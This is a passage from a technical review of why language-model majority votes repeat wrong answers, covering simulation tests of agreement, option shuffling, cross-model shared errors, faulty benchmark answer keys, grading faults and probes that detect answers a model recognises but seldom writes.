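In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to test whether strong agreement among the samples in a wrong vote reflects anything beyond a fixed preference for the wrong answer. They worked with several batches of samples per question, each large enough for its own vote.

1. They set aside one batch in which the vote was wrong.
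2. From the other batches for that question, they estimated how often the model gives the correct answer and how often it gives each wrong one.
3. They simulated new batches by drawing independent votes with those probabilities, and kept the batches in which the vote was wrong.
4. They compared the average agreement in the simulated batches with that in the real ones.

If the simulated wrong votes agreed 52% of the time and the real ones 65%, the simulation would reproduce 80% of the agreement. The remaining 20% would need another explanation, such as samples in the same batch influencing each other.

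Zhang and colleagues ran the test on five open-weight models, with four batches of 32 samples per question, a single prompt and a temperature of 0.7. They also ran it on Ding's published GPT-4.1 answers, which came in batches of 50. They report agreement on a scale that depends on accuracy. The table converts their figures back to ordinary percentages for GPQA Diamond.

| Model | Accuracy of one sample | Agreement when the vote is wrong | Share reproduced by the simulation |
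|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.7% | 67% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 41.6% | 58% | 101% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 49.0% | 67% | 100% |
| Gemma 4-26B | 46.2% | 86% | 100% |
| Gemma 4-31B | 46.9% | 93% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 38.5% | 73% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.2% | 77% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.4% | 87% | 92% |

Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often they repeat the same wrong answer. Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4-31B are about five points apart in accuracy, but agreement among wrong votes is 58% for Qwen and 93% for Gemma.

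For the open-weight models, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement on both GPQA and AIME. On AIME it slightly overshot, producing between 101% and 106% of the observed agreement. Zhang and colleagues traced the excess to step 2, where preferences estimated from a few batches look more concentrated than they are. When they ran the same procedure on artificial data from a voter with fixed preferences, it overshot by similar amounts.

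The preferences among wrong answers have to be specific to each question. Zhang and colleagues also simulated a voter that matched the model's accuracy on each question but had no preference among the wrong answers. For the GPT-4.1 models, this simulation reproduced only 34% to 55% of the observed agreement.

With question-specific preferences, the simulation still reproduced only 81% to 93% of GPT-4.1's agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME, including tests in which the models reasoned step by step. But the batches didn't share a fixed prompt. Ding's data came from 53 people who each wrote their own, so a question's answer distribution could differ between batches. Samples within a batch would then agree more than preferences averaged over the other batches predict.

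Zhang and colleagues tested whether such differences could be large enough to explain the gap by letting the simulated voter's preferences vary from batch to batch. On AIME, the simulated voter then produced 1.4 to 2.1 times as much agreement as the real batches. That is too much for a good fit, but it shows that variation between batches could easily explain the gap. The data can't show whether GPT-4.1 would still differ from the open-weight models if all of them received the same prompt.

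Zhang and colleagues call the agreement that the simulation reproduces "mechanical", but this doesn't rule out bias. The simulated voter prefers the wrong answer only because the real model gave that answer in other batches. If a model falsely believed that the average speed on the hill ride was 20, it would consistently favour that answer, and the simulation would reproduce its wrong answers perfectly. A misprinted answer key or a preference for one option position would produce the same result. The simulation therefore supports treating samples from one prompt as independent draws, as Bay and Yearick found for a small Llama model, but it can't identify where the preference comes from, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

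### When models reason for longer

Two other studies seem to contradict the finding that reasoning concentrates errors. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) made small reasoning models reason for longer. Each time a model was about to end its reasoning, the program replaced the ending with the word "Wait".

Accuracy rose and then fell as reasoning grew longer. On the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, a model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 82.2% to 87.3% as its average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, but its accuracy had dropped to 70.3% by about 16,000 tokens. In one problem, a man buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%. A model correctly put his profit at $70,000 after normal reasoning and again after 5,000 tokens, but after 12,000 tokens it answered that he had lost $10,000.

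The answers also became less predictable. On MATH-500, their entropy rose from 0.02 to 3.0, about the entropy of 20 equally likely answers. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that extra reasoning adds variance, which at first helps the model reach correct answers but later spreads its answers too widely. They base this on accuracy and entropy changing together, and don't test whether the entropy causes the early gain. A later paper, *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026), distinguishes overthinking that only wastes tokens from overthinking that turns right answers into wrong ones.

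Ghosal and colleagues kept one chain of reasoning fixed and repeatedly sampled only the final answer, so their entropy figures don't measure what Althoubi measured. An entropy of 0.02 means that a finished chain almost determines its answer, as Bahuguna also found, but it doesn't show that separate chains reach the same answer. Althoubi uses the low figure to argue that both studies found concentrated answers before the forced extension, but it can't support that comparison. Entropy also covers both correct and wrong answers, so it can rise just because a model that was reliably right has become unsure.

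Ghosal and colleagues used a similar number of tokens to generate several separate chains and took a majority vote. The 1.5B model's accuracy on GSM8K then rose by about 10 points instead of falling by about 12, so many of its errors on these problems were scattered enough across chains for a vote to remove them.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 with reasoning on, without forcing the models to continue reasoning. They measured "error-incoherence", the share of a model's total error that comes from variance, and found that it was higher on questions that led to longer reasoning. Since those questions are also harder, the researchers split the responses to each GPQA question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had a clearly higher variance share, although its accuracy was similar.

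A higher variance share doesn't always mean that wrong answers coincide less, as the following invented question shows. The example uses the squared-error version, one of three that Hägele and colleagues tried.

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 20% | 60% |
| Wrong answer A | 40% | 36% |
| Wrong answer B | 40% | 4% |
| Chance that two wrong answers match | 50% | 82% |
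| Entropy over all answers | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| Share of error from variance | 40% | 64% |
| Result of a very large vote | wrong | right |

With reasoning on, the wrong answers are more concentrated, but variance also accounts for more of the error. The correct answer is now the most common one, so a wrong sample more often differs from the model's usual answer. These errors can therefore be both more concentrated in Althoubi's sense and more incoherent in the sense used by Hägele and colleagues.

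The comparison within each GPQA question is harder to reconcile with Althoubi in this way, because if accuracy stays about the same while variance rises, the wrong answers have probably become more scattered. Still, the two findings don't contradict each other. A model may write a long response because it has made a mistake, tried several methods or failed to settle on an answer. Wrong answers could therefore be more scattered among long responses even if letting the model reason makes its errors more concentrated overall.

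Deliberately changing the amount of reasoning is a better test of its effect. When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, the setting that controls how much a model reasons, accuracy improved and the variance share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This result is closer to Althoubi's than to the pattern in naturally long responses.

Althoubi's comparison varies the length of reasoning, as the others do, but it also varies the type. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-8B still wrote an average of 1,922 tokens per GPQA question, against 9,458 with it on. Hägele and colleagues varied the prompt by placing ten different sets of worked examples before each GPQA question, so some of the variance they measured comes from the prompt and would not appear in repeated samples from a single prompt.

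### Larger models

Tan and colleagues found that repeated errors make up a larger share of all errors in larger models. Hägele and colleagues found that the effect of model size depends on question difficulty. They compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on MMLU questions, grouped by how long Qwen3-32B reasoned about them. On the easy questions, larger models' errors were more systematic. On the hardest, the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose with model size, although this trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions.

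The two results may fit together, because Tan and colleagues' trivia and science questions mostly require a short factual answer and are probably closer to the easy group. In Althoubi's figures, errors do not generally become more concentrated as models grow. With reasoning off, the 32B model had a lower collision index than the 8B model on all five benchmarks. With reasoning on, its index was lower on three and higher on two. These averages cover different questions for each model, because the larger one makes fewer errors.

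## Whether the wrong answer survives a change of wording, model or answer key

To find out where a wrong answer comes from, a test has to change the order of the options, the wording, the model or the answer key, because more samples from the same prompt can't show the cause. The table shows the results to expect under each of four possible causes.

| Why the wrong answer wins | Reorder the options | Reword the question | Ask other models |
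|---|---|---|---|
| The model favours a position | winner changes | winner usually stays | some share the preference |
| The wording misleads | winner stays | winner changes | some make the same mistake |
| The model holds a false belief | winner stays | winner stays | models that learned the same falsehood agree |
| The answer key is wrong | winner stays | winner stays | models that know the true answer agree |

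A false belief and a wrong answer key look almost the same in this table. An answer that survives every change is equally good evidence of either, so someone has to check the key to tell which it is. A faulty reasoning habit would also survive most changes.

The tests can also mislead. When two answers are nearly tied, two batches of samples from the original wording may have different winners, so a fair test samples the original wording again too. A rewording can give away the method. A model that usually answers 20 for the average speed on the hill ride might answer 15 if the new wording includes the instruction to divide the total distance by the total time.

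### The same questions under 53 people's prompts

The GPT-4.1 answers that Ding published came from an assignment in a graduate computer science course. Each of 53 people compared two OpenAI models, or two styles of prompt, on questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME. They wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1. The assignment produced 265,000 samples on 394 questions, and on average two or three people ran each question under the same condition.

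Ding measured how well agreement predicts whether the vote is right, using a rank correlation that is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt style and benchmark, the correlation was weaker on GPQA (0.20 to 0.38) than on AIME (0.31 to 0.59). The table shows the GPQA results.

| Model | Vote is right | At least 80% agreement | Vote is wrong despite 80% agreement | Confidently wrong for everyone |
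|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% | 14% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 59% | 28% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 28% |

When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the vote was wrong 48% of the time. The error rate when fewer samples agreed works out to about 65%, so agreement was somewhat informative. But GPT-4.1 was more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini without being more accurate. Roughly 70% of GPT-4.1's wrong votes had at least 80% agreement, compared with slightly under half of mini's.

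The last column shows the share of questions on which everyone who ran the model got a wrong vote with at least 80% agreement. For GPT-4.1 this was 28%, and on 50% of the questions at least one person got such a result. About 37% of GPT-4.1's batches were confidently wrong. If these had fallen on questions at random, two people would both have had one on 14% of questions, and three people on 5%. Many of these errors therefore survived a change of prompt. Zhang, Tang and colleagues also found this when they reproduced most of the agreement in wrong GPQA votes using preferences estimated from other people's batches. On AIME, Ding found that confident errors were often less stable, with no single wrong number recurring.

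The students in the coursework may have shared code, so their prompts may have varied less than 53 authors would suggest. Nobody recorded which version of each model answered, or when. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 GPQA questions with known model versions, one fixed prompt and 20 samples per question. GPT-4.1 again reached 80% agreement on more questions than mini (81% against 63%), and both had 48% accuracy. A change of version is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern.

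A larger gap is that the options stayed in the same order across the different prompts. A preference for option C would therefore produce the same answer from person to person, just as a false belief would.

### Shuffling the options

Ding tested this on 48 GPQA questions, with each letter the correct answer to 12 of them. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini answered each question 50 times with the options in their original order and 50 times in each of two random orders. Majority-vote accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1.

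The winning answer had the same content in every option order on only 35% of questions for mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. These figures include correct answers, so the share of questions with a consistent wrong answer is smaller. Near-ties probably account for some of the changes. Even so, strong agreement on a GPQA question under a single option order is weak evidence of what the model believes.

Both models chose D only about 15% of the time, whichever answer it contained. This can't explain why accuracy fell after the shuffle. The correct answers were evenly spread over the four letters beforehand, so avoiding D should have lowered accuracy about as much before the shuffle as after it. Either the original order helped mini for some other reason or part of the drop is chance. The 95% intervals for mini's accuracy overlap (35% to 65% before the shuffle and 19% to 41% after).

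### Rewording exam questions in finance

Newer models' errors seem to depend less on presentation, at least on questions they mostly get right. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 finance questions. Three quarters came from multiple-choice exams for financial analysts and market technicians, and the rest from FinQA, which asks for calculations from financial tables. Another model altered each question in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, paraphrasing, translating or adding irrelevant text, and wrote three variants for each way.

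The researchers compared the answer to the original question with the answers to its three variants. They scored consistency as

consistency = 1 − H / ln(n)

where n is the number of answers and H is their entropy. The score is 1 if all the answers match and 0 if all differ. Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8. Correct answers were consistent more often, 93% of the time. The error rate was 5.8% among consistent answers and 34% among the rest, so consistency was informative, but most of the errors were in the group that it would mark as safe.

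Two further results follow largely from the formula, so they add little independent support. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova report that the number of consistent errors hardly changes as the threshold rises from 0.6 to 1. With four answers, a three-to-one split scores 0.59 and no split scores between that and 1, so changing the threshold within that range can't change the count on multiple-choice questions. They also report that all the answers were identical in 77.7% of the consistent errors. That is 942 cases, the same as the number of consistent errors on the multiple-choice exams, where a score of 0.8 requires four identical answers. The other 271 equal the total for FinQA. The 77.7% therefore appears to reflect the mix of question formats.

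Even so, 56% of the wrong answers on the multiple-choice exams stayed the same in all four versions. Changing the instructions for reasoning serves as a rough control, because it mostly amounts to asking the same question again. For both models, consistent errors made up about 5% of cases under that change, 4% to 5% when the options were moved or relabelled, and 5% to 6% after a paraphrase. So an error that persisted when the question was asked again usually persisted when its presentation changed too.

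Bahuguna cites these results as supporting evidence from frontier models. But the models answered each version only once, without a vote, so the results measure a different quantity. They also can't show whether a model holds a false belief or the answer key is wrong, because either problem would persist through every rewording.

### Asking for the opposite

A model should give the same answer when a claim is paraphrased and the opposite answer when the claim is reversed. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used this to test 15 open-weight models in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. Each model separately judged the two statements in a pair, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. Exactly one statement in each pair was true.

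A model that accepts both a false statement and its true opposite has contradicted itself. A model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one is wrong but consistent, as it would be if it believed the false statement. The researchers looked at false statements that two models both accepted. After correcting for a general tendency to answer yes, they found that both models also accepted the opposite 30% to 78% of the time.

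Many of these shared errors therefore fail the standard of coherence under negation that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for beliefs. A vote over repeated answers to the false statement alone would have returned the same confident "true" whether or not the error met this standard.

### Whether other models choose the same wrong answer

If an unrelated model gives the same wrong answer, a quirk of one model's training can't be the whole explanation. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models by sampling each Claude model ten times on 46 of the GPQA questions GPT-4.1 had answered.

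| Claude model | Questions both models got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The chance figures account for how often each model chooses each letter, so a shared tendency to avoid D can't explain the matches. The result for Opus could still be luck (p = 0.07), and all three results are based on few questions. All four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions, including one where the key is B and every model answered D.

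Ding also found that Opus, like GPT-4.1, was the most consistent model of its family but not the most accurate. On 88% of the questions, at least 80% of its samples agreed, but its majority vote was right on only 58%, compared with 63% for Sonnet, a difference of about two of the 48 questions. Ding couldn't control the Claude models' temperature or switch off their internal reasoning, so the comparison across companies is exploratory.

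Larger data sets confirm that wrong answers match across models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed published answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on a leaderboard with four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on a leaderboard where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

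Random choice is a low bar for such a comparison, because exam writers choose some wrong options for being tempting, and two students who have never met will often pick the same one. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 models in a comparison got wrong. On some questions the models' answers were spread almost as widely as random guesses, and on others all 37 models chose the same option. The unanimous answers could be due to a very tempting wrong option, a popular falsehood or a misprint.

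### Why measures of overlap differ so much

The 60% that Kim and colleagues report and Tan and colleagues' finding that Llama 3.1-70B repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors can both be true, because they measure different things. Kim and colleagues start from questions that both models got wrong and check whether the answers match. Tan and colleagues start from Qwen's self-consistent errors and count those where Llama gives the same wrong answer in every sample. To illustrate with invented figures, if Llama were wrong on 40% of those questions, matched Qwen on 60% of these, and repeated itself every time on 40% of the matches, the overlap would be 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 9.6%. Tan and colleagues also used open-ended questions, on which two models are much less likely to match by accident than on questions with four options.

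The error rate of the second model matters as well. Gorbett and colleagues write the share of false claims that two models both accept as

shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. Take ρ = 0.3. If both models are wrong 10% of the time, they share errors on 3.7% of the claims, which is 37% of either model's errors. If the second model is wrong only 2% of the time, it shares about 15% of the first one's errors, and it couldn't share more than 20% even if it made no others. A low overlap with a more accurate model may therefore show only that the better model makes few mistakes.

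The finance study found a much higher overlap. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both made a consistent error in 159 of 4,264 cases. If each model made consistent errors at the overall rate of 5.2%, roughly 70% of each model's consistent errors were in cases where the other made one too. Both models are strong and similarly accurate, and most of the questions offered a few fixed options. An error also needed only four matching answers to count as consistent, while Tan and colleagues required 16.

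Zhang, Gondara and Novikova compare the 159 with 45 shared errors expected by chance. Two models that are each wrong about 10% of the time would share about 45 errors of any kind by chance, so the 159 should seemingly be replaced by 282, the observed number of shared errors of every kind. Neither comparison allows for some questions being harder than others, which alone would make two models fail together more often than expected by chance. The 4,264 cases also include the same questions several times with different changes.

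Choosing a model from another family helps only a little. When Gorbett and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a model represents a claim as true, the probes' errors correlated less across families (0.26) than within them (0.36). But probes on two models from different families both accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for two models from the same family. With another kind of probe, the rate of shared false acceptances was slightly higher across families than within them.

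### When the answer key is wrong

Every error count so far is correct only if the answer key is. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked samples from 15 older benchmarks for faulty questions and keys in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They ran several leading models and read every question that at least one model was marked wrong on. Some questions had an incorrect key, and others were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, such as a GSM8K problem in which the number of cattle stalls changes from ten to twenty halfway through.

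Of 300 sampled GSM8K questions, 26 were removed as badly written and one had its answer key corrected. The models' average number of errors then fell from 10.1 to 5.2, so 48% of the recorded errors came from faults in the benchmark. The share was 77% on SVAMP, another set of simple word problems, but only 5% on MMLU's high-school mathematics. The method finds only faults that made some model disagree with the key, so the true number of faults may be higher.

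Faulty questions matter most for the best models. Faults in the GSM8K sample lowered a model's score by about five marks out of 300 on average. The strongest models made one to three genuine errors on the cleaned questions, while the weakest, Mistral Small, made 19. If every model lost the same five marks, the faults would account for about 20% of Mistral Small's recorded errors and more than 60% of the best models'.

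Errors in the answer key also make a strong model look more confidently wrong than it is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have a misprinted key, and two models are tested on all of them. On the other 980, 30% of each model's genuine errors have high agreement. On the 20 with a misprinted key, the stronger model always gives the true answer with high agreement. The weaker model does so on 10 of them, and its votes on the other 10 are scattered and wrong.

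| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine errors on sound questions | 300 | 30 |
| of which have high agreement | 90 | 9 |
| True answers that the key marks wrong | 10 | 20 |
| All recorded errors | 320 | 50 |
| Recorded errors with high agreement | 100 (31%) | 29 (58%) |
| Share of those caused by misprints | 10% | 69% |

The share of marked errors with high agreement is nearly twice as large in the stronger model, although genuine errors are equally consistent in both. Two-thirds of the stronger model's high-agreement errors are correct answers that the key marks wrong. Mistakes in the key could explain part of the rising share of repeated errors that Tan and colleagues found in larger models. They could also explain part of the extra agreement that Kim and colleagues found between accurate models, since two models that both give the correct answer will appear to share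 an error whenever the key is wrong.

Questions on which many models agree against the key are a good place to look for errors in the key. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 study of statistics exams, checked each multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It reports two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions on one high-school exam. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes a larger check on medical questions. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, saw only the question, the options and the key, and chose its own answer before judging the key.

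On 94 questions, all twelve tested models were wrong and at least eight of them gave the same answer. The auditor flagged 59 of these, and on 45 it had chosen the same answer as the models. Removing every flagged question raised each model's accuracy by two to three points. But an AI auditor may make the same mistakes as the models it is checking, and clinicians have not yet reviewed the flagged questions.

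### GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam

Few people are qualified to judge whether a model or the answer key is right on the hardest tests. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a statistical signal that needs no expert. Stronger models should match the key more often than weaker ones on a sound question, and less often when the key is wrong. For each question, Land and Bikel fit two curves to the answers of 114 models, one in which the chance of matching the key rises towards 100% with ability and one in which it falls towards zero, and compare how well they fit.

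GPT-5.4 reviewed the 200 questions with the strongest signs of a wrong answer key. After reading other models' arguments for and against each key, it judged 95% of the keys to be wrong. Most of the questions came from preference tests, which ask which of two or more responses is better. On the preference questions with faulty keys, one reward model (a model that scores responses during training) matched the key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Its training data may have included the tests. A model can therefore score well by repeating the key's mistakes.

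Six of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions in the study fit the falling curve better. On these, weaker models answered almost at random, and stronger ones converged on one option that is wrong according to the key. Land and Bikel treat GPQA's keys as correct because experts wrote and checked them, and suggest that the strong models were misled by a well-made distractor. A wrong key would produce the same pattern, as Land and Bikel acknowledge when they use that pattern to find wrong keys elsewhere.

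Either way, six questions are about 4% of the set. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for everyone on 28% of GPQA questions, so wrong answer keys of this kind can explain only a small part of Ding's result. For a model that misses 5% of the questions, they could account for most of the errors.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions in many subjects, has more faults. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had specialists review every question with help from AI models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected the question or the worked explanation rather than the answer key.

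Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised set. On questions where the original wording or key was wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. Zhai and colleagues also found that a model's confidence was strongly associated with faults in the question or key, so confidence in an answer marked wrong was partly a sign of such faults. The models' attempts helped the reviewers find problems, which may have focused the audit on keys that the models disagreed with, although experts made the final decisions.

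Auditors make mistakes too. When Vendrow and colleagues compared their mathematics labels with those of an earlier expert review of MMLU, the two matched on 99 of 100 questions. On the remaining question, an expert had replaced a correct key with a wrong one.

### Answers that the program misreads or never sees

A correct answer can be marked wrong even when the question and answer key are sound. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) treats grading faults as a separate category from ambiguous questions and wrong keys, and gives the example of a program that takes the last number in a response as the answer. In the question about Henry's trip, a model might finish with "25 miles (about 40 km)". The program would record 40, which happens to be the wrong answer that PaLM gave. If the model always adds the conversion, every sample repeats the error and voting can't remove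 it.

Reading a model's answers more strictly can also change its score. When *The Metanym Game* (2026) counted only explicit final answers on GPQA Diamond, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 77.3% and GPT-4.1 mini's from 63.1% to 60.1%. These drops amount to seven of the 198 questions for Gemini and six for GPT-4.1 mini.

Researchers disagree about how to treat a response with no readable answer. Bahuguna drops it before the vote, Ding counts it as incorrect, and Zhang, Gondara and Novikova count it as disagreeing with every other answer. The choice changes the result for one of Bahuguna's questions, where 33 of Qwen's 65 samples had no readable answer. If "no answer" counts as a vote, it wins a majority and the question becomes a backfire.

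Responses that hit the length limit are a particular problem because they aren't a random selection. Suppose that 35 of 100 samples give the wrong answer, A, 25 give the correct answer, B, and 40 run out of tokens. A program that drops the unfinished responses returns A. But if reaching B takes a longer argument, perhaps 30 of the 40 would have ended in B, giving it 55 votes to A's 45. In that case the vote is wrong because of the token limit, and raising the limit would correct it without any change to the model.

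## Whether the model holds the right answer that the vote misses

Even when a program reads every response correctly, the vote can miss an answer that the model would recognise. On the hill ride, a model that usually writes 20 might choose 15 if it saw both, because it would only have to rate 15 above 20, not produce it from the question alone. The vote counts only what the model writes, so when the most common answer is wrong, the vote doesn't show whether the model can tell the right answer from the wrong one.

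### Ranking answers the model seldom writes

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure recognition by scoring a list of candidate answers and counting how often a correct one outscores a wrong one:

knowledge of a fact = (correct–wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–wrong pairs)

The result depends on the scoring method. External methods use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that it writes an answer, or that it replies "correct" when asked whether the answer is right. Internal methods can also use activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce its output. Hidden knowledge here means that an internal method ranks answers better than every external one.

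The internal method is a probe. The model reads the question followed by a candidate answer, and the probe multiplies each activation at one layer by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the answer is correct.

One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table shows the scores for Google's Gemma-2-9B.

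| Candidate | Probability of writing it | Rating when asked if it is correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | almost 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | almost 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

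A vote would return BMW, while the probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones. But even its top score is below 0.5, so if the probe were used to label each answer correct or incorrect, it would label them all incorrect, including the two that are correct.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. They sampled 1,000 answers per question at a temperature of 1. The probe beat the best external method for every model and type of question, with an average relative improvement of 40%. The improvement was 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma.

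On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. The researchers added the correct answer to the list whenever it was missing, and on 9% of all questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer even though the model had never written it. Luck can't explain this, since on the spouse questions the paper's counts imply roughly 220 different answers per question, and a random ranking would put the correct one first less than 1% of the time.

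The next table shows how often each way of choosing among the 1,000 samples gave a correct answer, averaged over the three models.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, for comparison | 21.2% |
| Majority vote | 22.0% |
| Highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the correct answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| Coverage | 44.3% |

On about 22% of the questions, the samples included a correct answer that the vote missed. The probe's net gain over the vote was only 1.7 points, so it also missed the correct answer on most of those questions. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of those correct samples were guesses. The larger gain, of 8.3 points, came from answers the model hadn't written.

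Later work also points to recall as the obstacle. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models and concluded that the models store many facts they can't retrieve directly. Letting a model think before answering recovered 40% to 65% of those facts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a model's rare correct answers, which made them its usual answers without teaching it new facts. This method works only if the correct answer sometimes appears in the model's samples.

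*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests recall without a probe by supplying the first token of the correct answer and letting the model complete the answer. Since any hint might narrow the options, as a control it also supplies the first token of a wrong answer of the same type and similar prior probability.

### Questions answered consistently wrong

In an earlier study, *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) sorted trivia questions by the pattern of 30 sampled answers to each. They called a question consistently incorrect if the same wrong answer made up at least half of the samples. Some of these questions still had at least one correct sample, which a probe could choose.

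Using the probe to choose among answers raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some categories, including questions classed as consistently incorrect that had at least one correct sample. A majority vote gets almost none of those questions right by definition, so any rule that sometimes chose a less common answer would do better on them. Overall accuracy also rose, which is better evidence, because a rule that departed from the vote at random would lose correct answers on other questions.

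Orgad and colleagues also trained probes on one of ten data sets and tested them on the others. The probes rarely beat a simple score based on output probabilities, except when the two tasks were similar, such as two kinds of factual question. The probes therefore do not meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of uniformity.

### What a probe might be reading

A probe can predict correctness without detecting anything like a belief. Tan and colleagues' probes caught errors that agreement missed, but they may have relied on something that usually accompanies truth, such as how likely the model is to give the answer.

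*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, labelling the one that the model preferred. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, one such probe on Qwen2.5-7B picked the correct answer 78% of the time, compared with 50% for choosing the answer with the highest average token log-probability. The probe had learned which answers the model preferred, and on this test the preferred answer was usually correct.

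They then trained probes with accurate correctness labels, but only on pairs in which the model preferred the wrong answer. On new questions, these probes did worse than the log-probability baseline in all twelve combinations of model and data set.

The same problem could affect the hidden-knowledge study. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding, using that answer as the positive example and a wrong answer sampled at high temperature as the negative one. Both answers were to the same question, so the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting whether the model knew the subject. But the greedy answer is usually the more probable of the two, so probability would predict the labels almost as well as truth does.

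The 1,000-sample test weakens this objection. If the probe had tracked only the probability of writing an answer, it would have given a very low rank to an answer that never appeared in the samples.

Another possible explanation is that Gekhman and colleagues' probe detects which answer the model would pick from a list. Yu and colleagues measured preference with that kind of choice, but Gekhman and colleagues didn't compare their probe with it. Picking the right answer from a list would still be recognition, but anyone could observe it without a probe by showing the model the list.

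The other possible explanation is that the probe partly recognises the data set's wording. The positive examples in training matched that wording exactly, and the correct answers added at test time came from the same data set. Ranking each added answer against wrong names from the data set would test this.

Even a probe that detects whether an answer is true may rely on information that the model doesn't use when it answers. Changing the activations tests this more directly. Yu and colleagues built a steering direction from the differences between correct and wrong answers, then added it to the activations of Gemma-3-4B. This pushed the model towards whichever answer it was already more likely to give, whether correct or wrong.

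Better probe training can remove some of these confounds. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), some earlier probes fell below chance when a model played a persona that asserts falsehoods, but a new probe passed all the confounder tests. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends keeping one probe fixed across conditions and separating the correct answer from the symbol the model writes.

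### A correct judgement behind a biased answer

Some of what probes find is also visible in the output probabilities. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half were valid, and the other half had a single change that made them invalid. The model answered yes every time. A vote wouldn't have helped, because yes was more probable than no on every question.

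The model answered yes to 600 invalid conclusions, but a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The difference between the model's own scores for yes and no also separated them, with an AUROC of 0.887. The score for yes usually exceeded the score for no by more when the conclusion was valid.

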